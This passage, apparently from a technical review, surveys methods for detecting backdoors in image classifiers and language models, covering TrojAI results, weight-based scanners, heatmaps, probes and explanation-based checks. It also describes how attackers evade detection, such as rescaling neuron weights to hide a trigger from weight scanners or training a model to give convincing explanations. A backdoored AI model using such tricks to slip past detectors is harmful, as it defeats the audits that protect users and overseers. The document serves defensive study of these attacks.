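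Published evaluations of backdoor defences often omit information an auditor needs. In a 2025 review, Abad and colleagues examined how 183 papers tested such defences. Researchers tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% on ImageNet. They rarely tested against attackers who knew about the defence, and almost never reported running time or memory use. Abad and colleagues also criticise how little the papers report about clean models, since an auditor needs this information for the base-rate calculation. About 80% of the papers came with source code, so an auditor who has clean models of the right kind can often measure a false-alarm rate herself.

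Abad and colleagues also ran over 3,000 experiments with existing defences. Results varied greatly with the dataset, network and attack, and were often much worse than published claims. A published detection rate is therefore a poor substitute for testing the defence on models like the one under audit.

### Heatmaps among current scanners

By the end of TrojAI, the teams had largely settled on weight analysis and trigger inversion. Reese and colleagues also describe attribution methods, but not as a main strategy. They consider weight analysis fast but less accurate on large models, where a trojan changes only a tiny part of the weight statistics. Weight analysis also gives the auditor only a probability that the model is trojaned, while inversion gives her a trigger to test. They call inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the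 models grew.

For future work, they suggest screening models by their weights and then checking the suspicious ones by trigger inversion. This is the same sequence as above, except that weight analysis replaces heatmaps as the first step, so the two are rival methods for screening.

Heatmap methods are much slower than DFBScanner and HTell, which take about 1 and 13 milliseconds per model, compared with roughly 50 seconds for NeuronInspect. DFBScanner computes several statistics of the last layer's weights and biases, because a backdoor may raise the target class's average weight in one network and its bias in another. HTell feeds random numbers into the last part of the network and checks whether it predicts one class unusually often. Neither needs clean images, and the benchmarks for both included triggers that change the whole image, which pixel heatmaps tend to miss.

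Both scanners were benchmarked on image classifiers, while TrojAI also covered much larger language models. That difference may explain why these results seem to contradict TrojAI's finding that weight analysis weakens on large models. Reese and colleagues also found that many detectors were very sensitive to training choices such as the learning rate, so the new scanners' false-alarm rates may not hold for models from other sources.

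Heatmaps have one advantage in principle. Suppose that in a plain ReLU network, a neuron just before the last layer has the value 3 when the trigger is present, and a weight of 4 to the target class. It adds 12 to the target's logit. An attacker can multiply the neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100. The neuron's value becomes 300 and its weight 0.04, so it still adds 12, and every prediction stays the same. But the last layer no longer has the large weight that DFBScanner might have detected. HTell would use random values between 0 and 1 for such a network, and a value in that range now adds at most 0.04 to the target's logit instead of 4.

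A gradient heatmap of the centred logits does not change, because it depends only on the function the network computes. To alter the map, the attacker would have to change that function, for example by training the backdoor to leave almost no gradient on clean images. The two kinds of test therefore fail in different ways, which is a reason to use both. TrojAI's evaluators found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, although the benefit varied on held-out models.

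If a follow-up confirms a backdoor, the safest response is usually to reject the model. Reese and colleagues report that nobody can yet guarantee that a trojan has been completely removed. They also advise organisations to check where data and models come from, filter inputs and monitor the model in use, rather than rely on model inspection alone.

### Language models

The heatmap test compares a fixed set of classes, which a generative language model lacks because it writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The attacker's target may be a whole sentence or a kind of behaviour, such as writing insecure code. *ConfGuard* (2025) gives this large output space as a reason defences designed for classifiers fail on language models. It instead looks for unusually high and steady confidence while the model writes the attacker's text, which appears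 only after a trigger has worked.

The trigger is also harder to locate in a text classifier. With an image classifier, a heatmap can highlight the corner where a sticker would go, because every clean image has that corner. A clean sentence has no position for a missing trigger word, so an attribution over its tokens can only assign importance to the words that are there.

Searching for the trigger is also harder in text than in images, partly because a program can brighten a pixel slightly and test whether the attack improves, but it cannot change a word by 1%. Short text triggers have fewer possibilities than small image triggers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^14 triggers of three tokens, compared with 10^65 colour patches of three by three pixels. But the number grows quickly with length, reaching about 10^94 for 20 tokens. A trigger may also be a topic or the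 course of a conversation, with no fixed wording.

Reese and colleagues conclude that these problems make traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, though their own results are better for simple triggers. In a 2024 TrojAI round where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, four teams' best detectors perfectly separated clean from backdoored language models. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers had made little difference. TrojAI did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters.

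The evaluators also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input, to detect when a trojan was active. The probes' best AUCs had a median of 0.993, and the signal was usually strong by the fourth of 32 layers. But the evaluators trained the probes on prompts that contained the trigger, which an auditor doesn't have before deployment.

Most recent attribution methods for language models also start from a suspicious input. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reports an AUC of about 0.99 on a model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors of unusual internal activity. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), attribution identified the trigger word in 499 of 500 cases on a model that handles images and text. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces a backdoored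 answer to the poisoned training examples behind it. It found them almost without error in a set of 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned, but it needs the training data and a prompt that already triggers the backdoor.

Language models that work as classifiers, for example to moderate posts, are closer to the image case because they have a fixed set of labels. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, ask such a model for a label and a short summary of its reason. They do not assume that the summary gives the real cause of the label. They only check whether it has an unusually weak connection to the input:

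D = 1 − max(G_lex, G_tfidf)

G_lex is the share of the summary's meaningful words that also occur in the input. G_tfidf measures how closely the summary resembles the most similar clause of the input, giving more weight to rare words. Suppose a film review complains about a dull plot, but a trigger makes the model label it "positive". If the model explains the label with the summary "charming story, brilliant cast", none of the words come from the review and D is close to 1. If the summary is "dull plot", D is 0 and the check misses the attack, even though the summary contradicts the label.

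The auditor sets a separate threshold for each label, using 256 clean examples and aiming to flag 5% of clean inputs. With four equally common labels, each threshold depends on roughly the three highest of 64 scores, so the actual false-alarm rate could differ noticeably from 5%. In tests with two models of seven billion parameters, five datasets and four kinds of attack, the method beat every detector that Liu and Zou compared it with. Like SentiNet, it checks inputs as they arrive, so it cannot establish before a model is used that the model has no backdoor. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a service with a million clean posts a day would have to review about 50,000 of them.

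An attacker can train the model to give a convincing summary along with the wrong label. To catch this, Liu and Zou also have the model quote the passages that support its label, then classify the quotes alone, the post without them, and separate parts of the post. If the whole post gets one label and most of its parts get another, a short trigger may be responsible. These checks improved detection, but attackers who had also trained the model's explanations could still get past them.
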